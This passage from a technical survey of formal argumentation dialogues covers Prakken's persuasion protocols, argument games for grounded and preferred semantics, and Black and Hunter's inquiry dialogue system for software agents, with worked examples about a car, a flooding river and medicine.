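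| Target | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| claim *p* | why *p* | concede *p* |
| why *p* | *p* since *S* | retract *p* |
| *p* since *S* | why *q*, for a premise *q* in *S*; a counterargument strong enough to defeat this one | concede *q*, for a premise *q* in *S*; concede *p* |

Nobody can reply to a concession or a retraction, so these moves end a line of dispute. A player may return to an old target with a new reply, but cannot repeat a reply to the same target or attack a point it has already conceded.

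At any stage, each attacking move (the opening move counts as one) is either *in* or *out*:

- A move is *in* if the other party has surrendered to it, or if all the attacking replies to it are *out*.
- Otherwise it is *out*.

A move with no replies is *in*. The other party surrenders to an argument only by conceding its conclusion, because conceding one premise leaves the other premises and the inference open to attack.

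The definition refers to itself, but in a finite dialogue it always gives exactly one answer, because one can start with the moves that have no replies and work back to the opening move. An infinite chain of attacks would have no last move to start from, and two opposite labellings would both satisfy the definition. The proponent is the current winner if the opening move is *in*, and the opponent is if it is *out*. There is therefore a winner at every point, whether or not either side has given in.

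Here is the conversation about the car, with P for Paul's moves and O for Olga's.

| Move | Content | Target | Type | Current winner afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | claim: the car is safe | None | Opening | Paul |
| O2 | why is it safe? | P1 | Attack | Olga |
| P3 | safe, since it has an airbag | O2 | Attack | Paul |
| O4 | concede: it has an airbag | P3 | Surrender | Paul |
| O5 | not safe, since newspapers report airbags expanding without cause | P3 | Attack | Olga |
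| P6 | concede: newspapers report this | O5 | Surrender | Olga |
| P7 | the reports do not show this, since newspapers are unreliable on technology | O5 | Attack | Paul |
| O8 | not safe, since its top speed is very high | P3 | Attack | Olga |

After P7, Paul is winning. P7, his undercutter, has no replies, so it is *in* and O5 is *out*. O5 was the only attack on P3, his argument from the airbag, since O4 only conceded a premise. P7 therefore reinstates P3, which is now *in*. That makes O2 *out* and P1 *in*.

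O8 reverses the result without attacking P7. It has no replies, so it is *in*, and it attacks P3, which is now *out*. O2 is therefore *in* and P1 is *out*. Olga is winning, although her newspaper argument is still defeated and she has not tried to defend it.

In a later version of the example, Paul retracts his claim in answer to O2. Under the rules of pure persuasion, no one has won until he does this. Under Prakken's rules, Olga was already ahead, and the retraction makes her lead permanent because a move stays *in* once the other party has surrendered to it.

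The labels resemble the accepted and defeated arguments of an argumentation framework, and Prakken proved that under certain conditions the current winner matches what the grounded extension supports. A framework contains only arguments, but in these dialogues an unanswered "why?" can also defeat a claim or an argument.

### Relevance

With so much freedom to choose targets, players can make irrelevant moves. Prakken's most permissive protocol, for "liberal dialogues", accepts almost any well-formed reply to any earlier move and relies on the players to cooperate. In one dialogue it permits, the proponent supports *q* with the premises *t* and *u*. The opponent challenges *t*, and the proponent retracts it and supports *q* with *v* instead. The opponent can still attack *u*, although the proponent's case for *q* no longer depends on it.

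Prakken's stricter protocol requires every reply to be relevant. An attack is relevant if it changes the status of the opening move, and therefore who is winning. A surrender is relevant if an attack on the same move would have been relevant. The turn passes as soon as the speaker becomes the current winner, so a normal turn consists of any number of surrenders followed by one attack, as in Olga's O4 and O5.

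After O8, Paul is losing and has to move. He could attack O8, for example by asking why Olga thinks the top speed is so high, or he could answer O2 with a new argument that does not mention airbags. Either move would make P1 *in*. A second objection to the newspaper reports would be irrelevant, because O5 is already *out*. If Paul defeats O8, however, it becomes relevant for Olga to defend the reports. She can leave P7 unanswered as long as she has a better move.

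The rule would have prevented Olga from raising the newspaper reports and the top speed in the same turn, because she was already winning after the first argument. This is inconvenient when the parties cannot respond to each other immediately, as in a parliamentary debate. Prakken therefore defines a weaker form of relevance, under which an attack is relevant if it gives the speaker an additional way of winning or removes one of the other party's. Olga can then give both arguments together, and Paul has to defeat both to be winning again.

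A simpler way to keep a dialogue focused is to allow only one reply to each move, but then Olga could not try another counterargument if her first one failed. Prakken also shows that this rule can be unfair in a less obvious way. A premise stated late in the dialogue may combine with an earlier one to yield a new argument against the opening move, but the opponent will already have used the only permitted reply to that move.

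Relevance here depends only on a move's position in the dialogue. The argument "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could therefore count as relevant, and the other party would have to object to the argument itself.

The requirement to name a target also excludes some sensible tactics. Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* gives the example of a witness who says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday. The witness says yes to both, and the prosecutor asks, "Aren't all students away then?" The first two questions attack nothing, and they work because the witness can't see where they lead. PPD can represent this exchange with its question locution, but it then also allows questions that lead nowhere.

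### Winning by asking why

When a winner is named at every stage, a stubborn party can no longer avoid defeat just by refusing to concede. It has to keep replying, but it can easily do so by asking for reasons. After O8, Paul can ask why the top speed is very high. If Olga cites the manual, he can ask why she believes the manual, and so on. Every challenge puts Paul ahead and every answer puts Olga ahead again, so the winner depends on when they stop. The ban on repeating a reply does not prevent this, because each new argument brings new premises to challenge. The commitment rules do not prevent it either, because a challenge commits Paul to nothing.

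Prakken calls this filibustering. Requiring moves to be relevant does not prevent it, since each of these challenges changes who is winning. He expects people to cooperate enough to follow conventions such as not challenging too much, but self-interested software "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing". A designer therefore has to write rules that prevent it.

One remedy is a context, Prakken's name for background knowledge that nobody may dispute. If the context includes the manufacturer's specifications, Paul has to stop questioning Olga when she reaches them. Krabbe similarly has axioms, which both parties agree to hold fixed throughout, so a party who rejects one has left the dialogue. But the parties must agree on the context beforehand, and they often could not have agreed on the statements they most need to settle.

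A second remedy shifts the burden of proof for some challenges, so that the challenger of *p* has to argue for not-*p* instead of waiting for an argument for *p*. Krabbe would allow this for presumptions, which are statements that stand until somebody gives a reason to give them up. In another version of the skating example, one speaker usually trusts the almanac but now questions it, and has to justify the doubt when the other replies, in effect, "Why not in this case?"

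Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, extended a persuasion protocol to let the parties argue about who should bear the burden of proof. They note that such disputes are often implicitly about the exact form of a rule. For instance, if Paul relies on the rule that a car with an airbag is safe unless the airbag is faulty, Olga has to show a fault. If the rule is instead that a car with a working airbag is safe, Paul has to show that his airbag works. The two rules involve nearly the same facts, but they lead to different winners when nobody knows whether the airbag works.

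### Adding an adjudicator

Parties who can argue about the burden of proof can also use that argument to stall, so someone else eventually has to decide. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) adds a neutral third player, the adjudicator, to the 2005 framework. The parties become a plaintiff and a defendant, who need to persuade the adjudicator rather than each other.

The model distinguishes three burdens, which everyday talk of "the burden of proof" runs together:

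- The burden of production falls on the party that has to offer evidence on an issue when somebody disputes it.
- The burden of persuasion falls on the party that loses an issue if the evidence is evenly balanced.
- The tactical burden falls on whoever is currently losing and must do something about it. Nobody assigns this burden, because it follows from the *in* and *out* labels.

In the argumentation phase, the parties move much as before. After each party's turn, the adjudicator can rule a move inadmissible, assign a burden of production, or end the phase. By default, a party must produce evidence for its own statements. A party can contest this by answering "why *p*?" with "why not-*p*?", and the adjudicator must then rule at once, unless the second challenge is inadmissible. This prevents the parties from passing the challenge back and forth indefinitely.

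In the decision phase, only the adjudicator moves. It can reject a premise, undercut an inference, or argue that one of two conflicting arguments is stronger (a priority argument). The adjudicator accepts any argument it does not challenge. The winner is whoever is ahead when the adjudicator finishes.

Prakken's main example is an invented dispute over 500 euros, based partly on Dutch civil law. The plaintiff says that the defendant signed a sales contract, received the goods and did not pay. The defendant admits receiving the goods and not paying but disputes the signature. The plaintiff tries to make the defendant prove that the signature is false, but the judge refuses because the party that relies on a signature of this kind must show that it is genuine. The plaintiff then points to three known signatures that look the same, and the defendant points to one that looks different.

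The defendant also argues that he was insane when he agreed to the contract, and produces a court document. This time the judge puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, because a paper that looks like an official document counts as one until somebody proves otherwise. The plaintiff offers a laboratory report stating that the document is a forgery, but the judge excludes it because it arrived too late. Finally, the plaintiff argues that he could not have known of the insanity, because the defendant looked normal throughout.

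When the judge closes the argumentation phase, the defendant is ahead because his evidence about the signature still blocks the plaintiff's. The judge first rules that the plaintiff's evidence on the signature is more convincing, which puts the plaintiff ahead. The judge then undercuts the plaintiff's last argument on the ground that looking normal is not enough to show that the plaintiff could not have known, since he could have checked the court's register. This restores the defence of insanity, so the defendant wins.

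An adjudicator can stop a filibuster by reversing the burden or closing the argument, but the result then depends on the adjudicator's judgement as well as on the arguments. In the example, neither party had mentioned the register, and the plaintiff had no chance to reply. The judge might be wrong about the register, and the rules provide no way to detect the error.

If the defendant concedes the plaintiff's main claim, or the plaintiff retracts it, the adjudicator can only end the dialogue and cannot change the result, as in pure persuasion. Otherwise the adjudicator's rulings are final. In the basic model, the adjudicator also assigns each burden of persuasion before the decision phase, without giving reasons. Prakken suggests adding the logic for reasoning about these assignments from Prakken and Sartor's *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, so that the parties could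 argue the point before the adjudicator rules. He would still not let them attack the ruling afterwards, and he treats an appeal as a new dialogue.

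## Games in which a winning strategy proves an argument acceptable

A party can win a persuasion dialogue because the other side missed its best reply. Suppose Upper's argument faces two objections and Upper can answer only one of them. If Lower raises only that one, Upper wins, although Lower could have won by raising the other. A single win therefore proves little compared with a winning strategy, which guarantees a win whatever the other side does. As Prakken recounts, the dialogue logic of Lorenzen and Lorenz already used winning strategies to define logical consequence, so that a conclusion follows if its proponent has one.

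Argument games are played on a fixed argumentation framework that both players can see in full. The proponent, P, states the argument under test. The opponent, O, attacks it with another argument from the framework, P attacks that one, and so on until one player cannot move and loses. The players make no claims, challenges or concessions. A strategy for P is a tree that contains every legal reply by O and one answer by P to each, and it is a winning strategy if P wins along every branch. One program can play both sides.

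### The game for the grounded extension

This game puts the heavier burden on P. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives it these rules:

- O's argument must attack P's last argument.
- P's argument must attack O's last argument, which must not attack it back.
- P may not repeat an argument, but O may.

Allowing P to reply with arguments that O's last argument attacks back would not change what P can prove. Modgil and Caminada (2009), in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, allow such replies in the basic version of their game, which makes the effect of the ban on repetition clearer.

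Take a framework with three arguments:

- *A*: The river will flood tonight, since the gauge reads four metres.
- *B*: The river will stay within its banks, since the reservoir has room for the water.
- *C*: The farmer should move the cattle, since the river will cover the meadow tonight.

*A* and *B* attack each other, and *B* also attacks *C* by contradicting its premise. To test *C*, P states it, O replies with *B*, and P replies with *A*, the only argument that attacks *B*. O then plays *B* again, and P loses because the rules forbid P from repeating *A*. This is the correct result, because every argument here has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. *A*'s only defence against *B* is *A* itself, and the grounded extension excludes arguments whose only defence is circular.

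The proof that the game always gives the right result is short for finite frameworks. One computes the grounded extension in rounds, starting with the arguments that have no attackers.

Soundness means that P can only prove members of the grounded extension. Suppose P has a winning strategy. Each branch of the strategy tree ends with an argument of P's that O cannot attack. Since O may play any attacker, this argument has no attackers and enters the extension in the first round. For P's previous argument on the branch, the tree contains every attacker and an answer to each. If those answers belong to the extension, they defend the argument, so it belongs too. Repeating this step up the tree shows that the opening argument also belongs to the extension.

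Completeness means that P can prove every argument in the extension. An argument enters the extension only once arguments from earlier rounds attack all of its attackers, so P can answer any attack by O with one of those earlier arguments. Each reply comes from an earlier round than P's previous argument, so P never has to repeat itself and eventually reaches an argument that O cannot attack.

### The game for membership of some preferred extension

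Every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension, so P only has to find an admissible set that contains the opening argument. Gerard Vreeswijk and Prakken published a game for this in 2000. P must still answer O's last move, but O may go back and attack any earlier argument of P's, which starts a new line of play. O may not give the same reply to the same move twice. The rules on repetition are almost the reverse of those in the grounded game:

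| | Grounded game | Preferred game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P repeats its own argument | Illegal | Legal |
| O repeats its own argument | Legal | Illegal within one line of play |
| P uses an argument of O's | Legal, but never helps | Illegal |
| O uses an argument of P's | Legal | O wins at once |

In the cattle example, the game again opens with *C*, *B*, *A*, but this time O has no move left. The only attacker of *A* is *B*, which O has already used in this line, and O cannot go back to *C* because it has already attacked *C* with *B*. P wins, and its arguments form the preferred extension {*A*, *C*}. The other preferred extension is {*B*}.

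The rule that O wins by using P's own argument exposes contradictions among P's arguments. An example in Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* amounts to adding an attack from *A* to *C*. P opens with *C*, O plays *B*, and P answers with *A*. O then attacks *C* with *A* and wins. P needs *A* to defend *C* but cannot hold both, so no admissible set contains *C*.

If P wins against O's best possible play, P's arguments form an admissible set. No two of them conflict, because O would have used one against the other and won. They also answer every attacker, because O would have played any attacker left unanswered. Conversely, if an admissible set contains the opening argument, P can win by choosing every reply from that set.

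Caminada compares this game to Socratic questioning, in which one person defends a position and the other tries to lead him into a contradiction. It tests whether a reasonable person can accept the argument, while the grounded game tests whether a reasonable person has to. Given the information in the example, one can consistently hold that the farmer should move the cattle, but one does not have to hold it.

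### How hard the questions are

A program can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the framework's size. The round-by-round construction settles at least one argument in every round except the last, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of arguments.

Deciding whether some preferred extension contains an argument is NP-complete. A proposed admissible set is easy to check, but no known algorithm always quickly finds one that contains the argument. Deciding whether *every* preferred extension contains the argument is thought to be harder still, because it is complete for Π₂ᵖ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Modgil and Caminada describe a game for this question in which the players exchange whole admissible sets. To defend the cattle argument *C*, P might offer {*A*, *C*}, and O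 would answer with {*B*}, which conflicts with it. P then needs an admissible set that contains *C* and is compatible with {*B*}. No such set exists, so *C* is not in every preferred extension.

A winning strategy can be very large, even for an easy question. Caminada gives a family of frameworks in which the tree for the grounded game keeps splitting because the same arguments recur on different branches. By his formula, the tree for such a framework with 44 arguments has 2,048 branches.

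His own game for the grounded extension avoids this by adding concessions and retractions. P says that an argument has to be the case, and O says that one of its attackers can be the case. Once O has retracted every attacker of an argument, it must concede the argument and then retract whatever that argument attacks. The players settle each argument only once, so the same framework takes 88 moves. A single game won by P is also enough to prove that an argument is in the grounded extension, without a tree of alternatives. One win was also enough in an earlier game, modelled on Mackenzie's, from Caminada and Podlaszewski's *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, but P sometimes needed O's cooperation to win.

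The preferred game also needs only one finished game, because O can go back and try every possible attack within a single game. Prakken credits this result to Wu.

### Disputes in which new information arrives

Real disputants add information as they go, and people usually care who won the dispute that took place, not who could have won it. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, asks whether the rules of an argument game still work under these conditions. He sets two requirements:

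- Soundness: if P wins, its opening argument is provable from what the parties have said.
- Fairness: if the opening argument becomes provable from what they have said, P can go on to win as long as nobody adds new information.

Prakken lets the game's designer decide whether "what the parties have said" covers only the arguments they stated or also any argument that follows from their combined premises. The first option fits some civil lawsuits, in which an argument that neither party made has no legal effect, even if the evidence supports it.

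An easy way to satisfy both requirements is to collect all the information at the end and compute the winner from it, as Gordon's Pleadings Game and several other systems did. Prakken objects that this method does the work twice and gives human users a result that is hard to follow. The method also leaves the rules of debate with little purpose, since the players could just as well "shout" anything at each other. He would rather determine the winner from the moves themselves.

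That turns out to be difficult, because some protocols that work on a fixed framework lose soundness or fairness when information arrives during play. Consider a rule that lets players go back only to moves in the current line:

| Move | Speaker | Replies to | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Upper | None | The river will flood, since the gauge reads four metres |
| 2 | Lower | 1 | A notice lists the gauge as faulty, so the reading is no evidence |
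| 3 | Upper | 2 | The crew replaced the gauge this morning, so the notice is out of date |
| 4 | Lower | 1 | The river will not flood, since the reservoir has room |
| 5 | Upper | 4 | The reservoir is full, since the crew spent all day there and measured it |

Move 5 gives Lower a good argument against move 3, because a crew that spent all day at the reservoir cannot have replaced the gauge this morning. But the current line consists of moves 1, 4 and 5, so Lower may not reply to move 3. If Lower has no other reply, Upper wins with an argument that is no longer acceptable given the information both agents have provided.

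Prakken then defines a protocol that is sound and fair, assuming the parties add information but never withdraw it. In Prakken's 2005 framework, players can reply to any earlier move, so Lower could use its new argument.

### Building the arguments together

In these disputes, a single player still supplies each argument in full. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) lets two agents construct arguments jointly. It uses assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument derives a claim from rules and assumptions. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

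After the opening claim, an agent can pass or contribute a rule, an assumption or a contrary. Upper might supply the rule that the river will flood if the gauge reads four metres and is working. Lower might supply the reading, and Upper might assume that the gauge is working. Lower can then name "the gauge is faulty" as the contrary of that assumption and look for rules that lead to it. Together, these contributions form a framework, and the dialogue succeeds if the opening claim is acceptable in it.

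Fan and Toni avoid recomputing the whole result at the end. A legal-move function returns the utterances that an agent may make next, and an outcome function returns true or false for the dialogue so far. The legal moves build up a tree of arguments and counterarguments in the background, and the outcome function checks whatever the legal moves did not already guarantee. If the check succeeds, the claim is acceptable. They prove this for three standards, using conditions on trees in which every attack on P has an answer:

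- For an admissible set, P must not rely on any assumption that it attacks in O's arguments.
- For the grounded extension, the tree must also be finite.
- For the ideal extension, the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension, O must have no admissible tree of its own for any of its arguments.

The cattle argument meets only the first of these standards. Its tree runs *C*, *B*, *A*, *B*, *A* and so on forever, and O can defend *B* just as well as P can defend *A*. By banning repetition, the earlier games give the same results for the first two standards without an infinite tree.

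These are soundness results. A successful dialogue shows that the claim is acceptable, but an unsuccessful one does not show that it isn't.

### Using a dialogue as an explanation

Most people would learn little from hearing that a conclusion belongs to the least fixed point of a function. Caminada suggests letting them argue with the system instead. In his example, a program recommends a medicine as the most effective, the doctor objects that the patient is diabetic and could suffer side effects, and the program replies that these were minor in recent studies. He expects such exchanges to make users more confident in the answer, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

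*Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) applies the idea to databases that contain contradictions. In its example, a user asks whether Victor is a researcher. The proponent says yes, because Victor teaches a graduate course, which makes him a full professor and therefore a researcher. The opponent replies that Victor is a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. The proponent answers that Victor also teaches that course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers cannot be teaching assistants. The opponent has no further argument and concedes.

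Ho and Schlobach prove that their dialogues are sound and complete for several standards of acceptance. This example uses the weak standard, and the correct answer is only that Victor is *possibly* a researcher, because the opponent could defend the opposite view equally well. The concession at the end could easily mislead a user about this, so an explanation of this kind probably needs to include the rival defence too.

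Shortening a dialogue can also make it a worse explanation. Modgil and Caminada describe a faster version of the preferred game that bars O from playing any argument that P's arguments already attack. The result is the same, but the user no longer sees how P would answer those arguments.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue meant to help a person understand a system's decision, rather than agree with it. The person can query the decision or refute the system's reasons, and the system can support its decision or refute the person's objections. The dialogue ends when the person has no more questions or counterarguments and says "understand", a locution that replaces the usual "concede". By then the person should be able to derive the decision from what they take the system to know, even if they think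 the system is wrong. Vasileiou and colleagues tried this with human participants, using a home robot that had lost its internet connection, and considered the results promising.

### What the match guarantees

A soundness theorem guarantees that the winning conclusion follows, by the chosen standard, from what the participants put forward. Information an agent withholds has no effect, so other researchers compare outcomes with the agents' pooled beliefs. False information counts as much as true information unless somebody refutes it, and Fan and Toni allow agents to utter "made-up" rules. If Upper invents the crew's visit to the gauge and Lower cannot refute it, the flood warning is acceptable in the resulting framework, even though the gauge is still broken.

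## Inquiry dialogues: agents establishing a conclusion together

In an inquiry, no agent knows the answer at the start, and the participants try to find it together. Usually none of them gains from a particular answer, so they have less reason to withhold or invent information. An agent should also accept the defeat of its own arguments if that leads to a better joint conclusion, whereas in a persuasion dialogue it would try to protect them.

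Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter designed a system for inquiry dialogues with medicine in mind. Black intended *A Generative Framework for Argumentation-Based Inquiry Dialogues* (2006) to inform a Cancer Research UK project on software agents that support the doctors and nurses treating the same patient. One agent might hold the patient's record and another the treatment guidelines. Since a wrong conclusion could harm the patient, Black wanted to be able to predict what the agents would conclude from given information.

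Black and Hunter define two kinds of inquiry in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*. In an argument inquiry, two agents try to construct an argument for a claim, without checking whether other arguments defeat it. In a warrant inquiry, they also look for counterarguments, and for replies to those, to find out whether the argument survives.

### Beliefs and moves

The system adapts a logic by García and Simari called Defeasible Logic Programming. A belief is either a fact, such as *a*, or a rule, such as "if *a* and *b* then *c*". Each belief has a preference level, with 1 the most preferred. A rule from an established clinical guideline might have level 1, and a rule from a small trial might have level 3. All facts and rules are defeasible because medical knowledge is often incomplete and unreliable. An agent's belief base may contain both *a* and not-*a*. An argument is a claim plus a consistent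 set of beliefs from which it follows, with no unnecessary beliefs.

There are only three locutions:

- *open* starts an inquiry of either kind on a topic.
- *assert* puts forward an argument and adds the beliefs that support it to the speaker's commitment store.
- *close* proposes to end the current inquiry.

An inquiry ends when both agents play *close* one after the other. An agent that has proposed to close can speak again if the other agent's next move gives it something to add. Agents cannot retract anything, so their commitment stores only grow, and each agent may use the contents of the other's store in its own arguments.

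### Building one argument from two belief bases

The topic of an argument inquiry is a rule whose conclusion the agents hope to establish. Opening the inquiry creates a query store (also called a question store), which lists the rule's premises and its conclusion. The agents may assert arguments only for statements on this list. An agent that knows another rule leading to one of these statements can open a nested argument inquiry about that rule, with its own query store. The agents work backwards from the conclusion to facts that one of them already believes.

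Suppose two water-monitoring agents, Upper and Lower, want to know whether the river will flood. Let *a* be "the hills had heavy rain", *b* "the reservoir is full" and *c* "the river will flood". Upper believes *a* and "if *b* then *c*". Lower believes only "if *a* then *b*". Neither can argue for *c* on its own, because Upper has no rule linking the rain to the reservoir and Lower has no facts.

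| Move | Speaker | Locution | Current query store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Upper | open "if *b* then *c*" | *b*, *c* |
| 2 | Lower | open "if *a* then *b*" | *a*, *b* |
| 3 | Upper | assert *a* | *a*, *b* |
| 4 | Lower | assert *b*, from *a* and "if *a* then *b*" | *a*, *b* |
| 5 | Upper | close "if *a* then *b*" | *a*, *b* |
| 6 | Lower | close "if *a* then *b*" | *a*, *b* |
| 7 | Upper | assert *c*, from *a*, "if *a* then *b*" and "if *b* then *c*" | *b*, *c* |
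| 8 | Lower | close "if *b* then *c*" | *b*, *c* |
| 9 | Upper | close "if *b* then *c*" | *b*, *c* |

Upper has no reason to mention the rain until move 2, when Lower's rule adds *a* to a query store. At move 7, Upper uses Lower's rule, which has been in Lower's commitment store since move 4.

### Testing the argument against its rivals

The topic of a warrant inquiry is a fact, such as *c*. The first argument that either agent asserts for this fact becomes the root of a tree. Each argument's children are the arguments that defeat it.

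An argument is only as strong as the least preferred belief it uses. It attacks another argument by contradicting that argument's final claim or one of its intermediate claims. The attack succeeds if the attacker is at least as preferred as the part it contradicts. García and Simari's further conditions rule out circular branches and keep each side's arguments on a branch consistent with one another. If an attacker is equal in strength to its target, a reply to the attacker must be strictly stronger than the attacker.

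As with Prakken's *in* and *out* labels, an argument in the finished tree is undefeated if every argument directly below it is defeated. The inquiry returns the root argument if it is undefeated, and nothing otherwise.

To keep the agents on the subject, the protocol lets them assert an argument only if it is the first one for the topic or changes the tree. Within a warrant inquiry, they can also open an argument inquiry about a rule that might yield the first argument for the topic or contradict something that follows from the commitment stores. Without these nested inquiries, the tree would lack any counterargument whose parts are split between agents. A warrant inquiry cannot contain another warrant inquiry. However, *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion* (Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, 2012) presents a system in which inquiries take place within a process of deciding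 how to act.

Black and Hunter illustrate a warrant inquiry with a patient who may need a mammogram (they warn readers not to rely on the medicine). The patient's agent believes that she has breast pain, that the pain is non-cyclical, and that she is pregnant. The surgeon's agent has a level 3 rule for performing a mammogram when breast pain is non-cyclical and a level 1 rule against performing one during pregnancy.

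The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry about the mammogram, then a nested argument inquiry about the first of its rules. The patient's agent supplies the two facts about pain, and the surgeon's agent asserts the argument for a mammogram. The surgeon's agent then opens an argument inquiry about the second rule, learns that the patient is pregnant, and asserts the argument against a mammogram. The belief that the patient is pregnant has level 2, so the argument against the mammogram also has level 2 and defeats the argument for it, which has level 3. The inquiry ends after 17 moves and returns nothing. Before the inquiry, neither agent could have constructed either argument.

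### A strategy that selects one move

Most dialogue systems leave the choice among legal moves open, which makes it hard to prove what the agents will conclude. Black and Hunter therefore add what they call the exhaustive strategy, which selects exactly one legal move at each turn:

1. If the agent can construct a legal argument from its own beliefs and the other's commitment store, it asserts one.
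2. If not, but it believes a rule about which it may open an argument inquiry, it opens one.
3. Otherwise it closes.

When several arguments or rules qualify, an arbitrary numbering of the formulas breaks the tie.

The exhaustive strategy is also much of what makes these dialogues inquiries. Black and Hunter point out that Prakken's liberal persuasion dialogues look very similar, since their participants also build up a structure of arguments and counterarguments. The two differ in how agents choose among their legal moves. An agent following the exhaustive strategy has to assert a fact as soon as it becomes relevant, even a damaging one that an agent trying to persuade might hold back.

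### What the theorems guarantee

The standard of comparison is a single agent that holds the pooled beliefs, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two belief bases. Black and Hunter prove that, if both agents follow the exhaustive strategy, every inquiry can run to an end and then has these properties:

- In an argument inquiry, the agents have found exactly the arguments for statements in the query store that someone could construct from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂.
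- In a warrant inquiry, the tree is identical to the one that Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ gives for the same root argument. The root is therefore undefeated in the dialogue exactly when it is undefeated given the pooled beliefs.

Inquiries end because the agents have finite belief bases and may not repeat an *assert* or *open* move.

Soundness is easier to prove than completeness. Agents assert only what they can derive from their own beliefs and the other's commitment store, so everything that enters a store was already in Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. Any argument they find can therefore be built from their pooled beliefs.

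Completeness follows because an agent closes only when it has nothing left to assert or open. By the end of an argument inquiry, the agents have asserted every fact in the query store that they believe, and opened a nested inquiry for every rule they know whose conclusion is in the store. Each nested inquiry adds that rule's premises to a new query store, and the same reasoning applies to them until only facts remain. If a counterargument were missing from a warrant inquiry, adding it would change the tree, so some agent could still assert it or open an inquiry to find its parts.

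Earlier results of this kind needed assumptions about how the beliefs are divided between the agents, for example that each argument can be constructed by one agent alone, but these theorems need no such assumptions.

The second theorem covers only the root argument, so it guarantees less than it may seem to. Suppose Upper can argue for a flood from either a gauge reading or a rainfall forecast. Lower has better evidence that the gauge reading is wrong but no answer to the forecast. If the arbitrary numbering makes Upper assert the gauge argument first, that argument becomes the root, Lower defeats it, and the inquiry returns nothing, although the pooled beliefs contain an undefeated argument for a flood. If the forecast argument came first, the inquiry would succeed. The theorem holds in both cases, but a user who asks about the flood rather than about one argument could draw the wrong conclusion.

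Honesty is a more demanding condition. As with FIPA's sincerity rule, nobody can check whether an agent believes what it asserts or has said everything relevant. An agent may always play *close*. If Upper had done so at move 3 instead of asserting *a*, the inquiry could have ended legally without an argument for *c*. An invented fact would likewise make the result unsound. The guarantee thus depends on both agents following the strategy.

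Pooled beliefs are not always the best standard either. In Black and Hunter's example, a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, and the ideal outcome might be what the consultant would conclude without the student's beliefs. If the agents share a false belief, the theorems guarantee only that they will draw the same conclusions from it as a single agent would.

### How an earlier protocol misses an argument

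Amgoud, Maudet, Parsons and Wooldridge had already published a protocol for finding an argument jointly. Black shows how it can fail. Two agents are looking for an argument for *a*. The first believes "if *b* then *a*", and the second believes *c* and "if *c* then *a*". The first agent asserts its rule, the second accepts it, both pass, and the dialogue ends without success.

The second agent could have constructed an argument for *a* from its own beliefs alone. In Black and Hunter's system, it would have had to assert this argument on its first turn. Black did not intend the example as a criticism, since the group had kept its protocols simple to study their properties.

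The other inquiry protocol at the time came from McBurney and Parsons's work on the Risk Agora, a forum for debating scientific risks. The protocol let agents exchange arguments but not build one together. Neither group provided a strategy for choosing moves.

### Why the agents do not simply pool their beliefs

Black and Hunter describe an inquiry as a joint search in which agents share only what could be relevant to the topic. Merging the two belief bases and letting one program do the reasoning seems a simpler way to reach the conclusion that the pooled beliefs support, and Black and Hunter agree that this is sometimes better. But privacy rules may forbid an agent to hand over all its data, as with medical records, and large belief bases may be impractical to transmit.

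How much privacy this gives depends on the topic. In the mammogram example the agents disclose everything they believe, although a real patient's record would contain much that never came up. An agent following the exhaustive strategy also cannot refuse to disclose a relevant fact, however sensitive. Reaching the result does not require all of this disclosure, and Black designed a second strategy that leaves out redundant parts of the tree. Its tree is never larger than the exhaustive strategy's and is sometimes smaller, and the same guarantees hold.

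### Arguments with unstated premises

People rarely state every premise of an argument. A man who tells his wife that she needs an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain leaves out the rule that connects rain with needing an umbrella. Logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. In *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter (2008) let agents use enthymemes too. They also give another reason for agents not to pool their beliefs, which is that artificial agents may need to hold such dialogues with people.

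Each agent privately estimates, from 0 to 1, how far it can treat each statement as common knowledge with the other agent. A speaker may leave out any premise with an estimate of at least 0.5. The hearer tries to supply the missing premises from its own list of common knowledge. If it succeeds, it plays *agree*. Otherwise, it plays *quiz*, and the speaker repeats the argument with one more premise.

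For example, Lower might believe that the river will flood if the reservoir is full and the rain continues. Lower believes that both conditions hold and assumes that Upper takes them for granted, so it states only the rule. Upper takes for granted only that the rain will continue, so it plays *quiz*. Lower adds that the reservoir is full, and Upper agrees. Lower then reduces its estimate that the full reservoir is common knowledge, which is a little odd because Upper has just heard about it.

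These dialogues always end, because in the worst case the speaker states the whole argument. If the pooled beliefs contain an argument for the topic, one agent will agree to an argument for it. But when the speaker leaves out a premise, the hearer may supply the wrong one. If Lower states the two conditions and leaves out the rule, Upper might supply a different rule, that a full reservoir is enough for a flood. The agents would then agree on the conclusion without noticing that they had different reasons for it, and Upper might later predict a flood in dry weather. Unlike a warrant inquiry, this system also does not check the argument against counterarguments.

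### Missing and contradictory information

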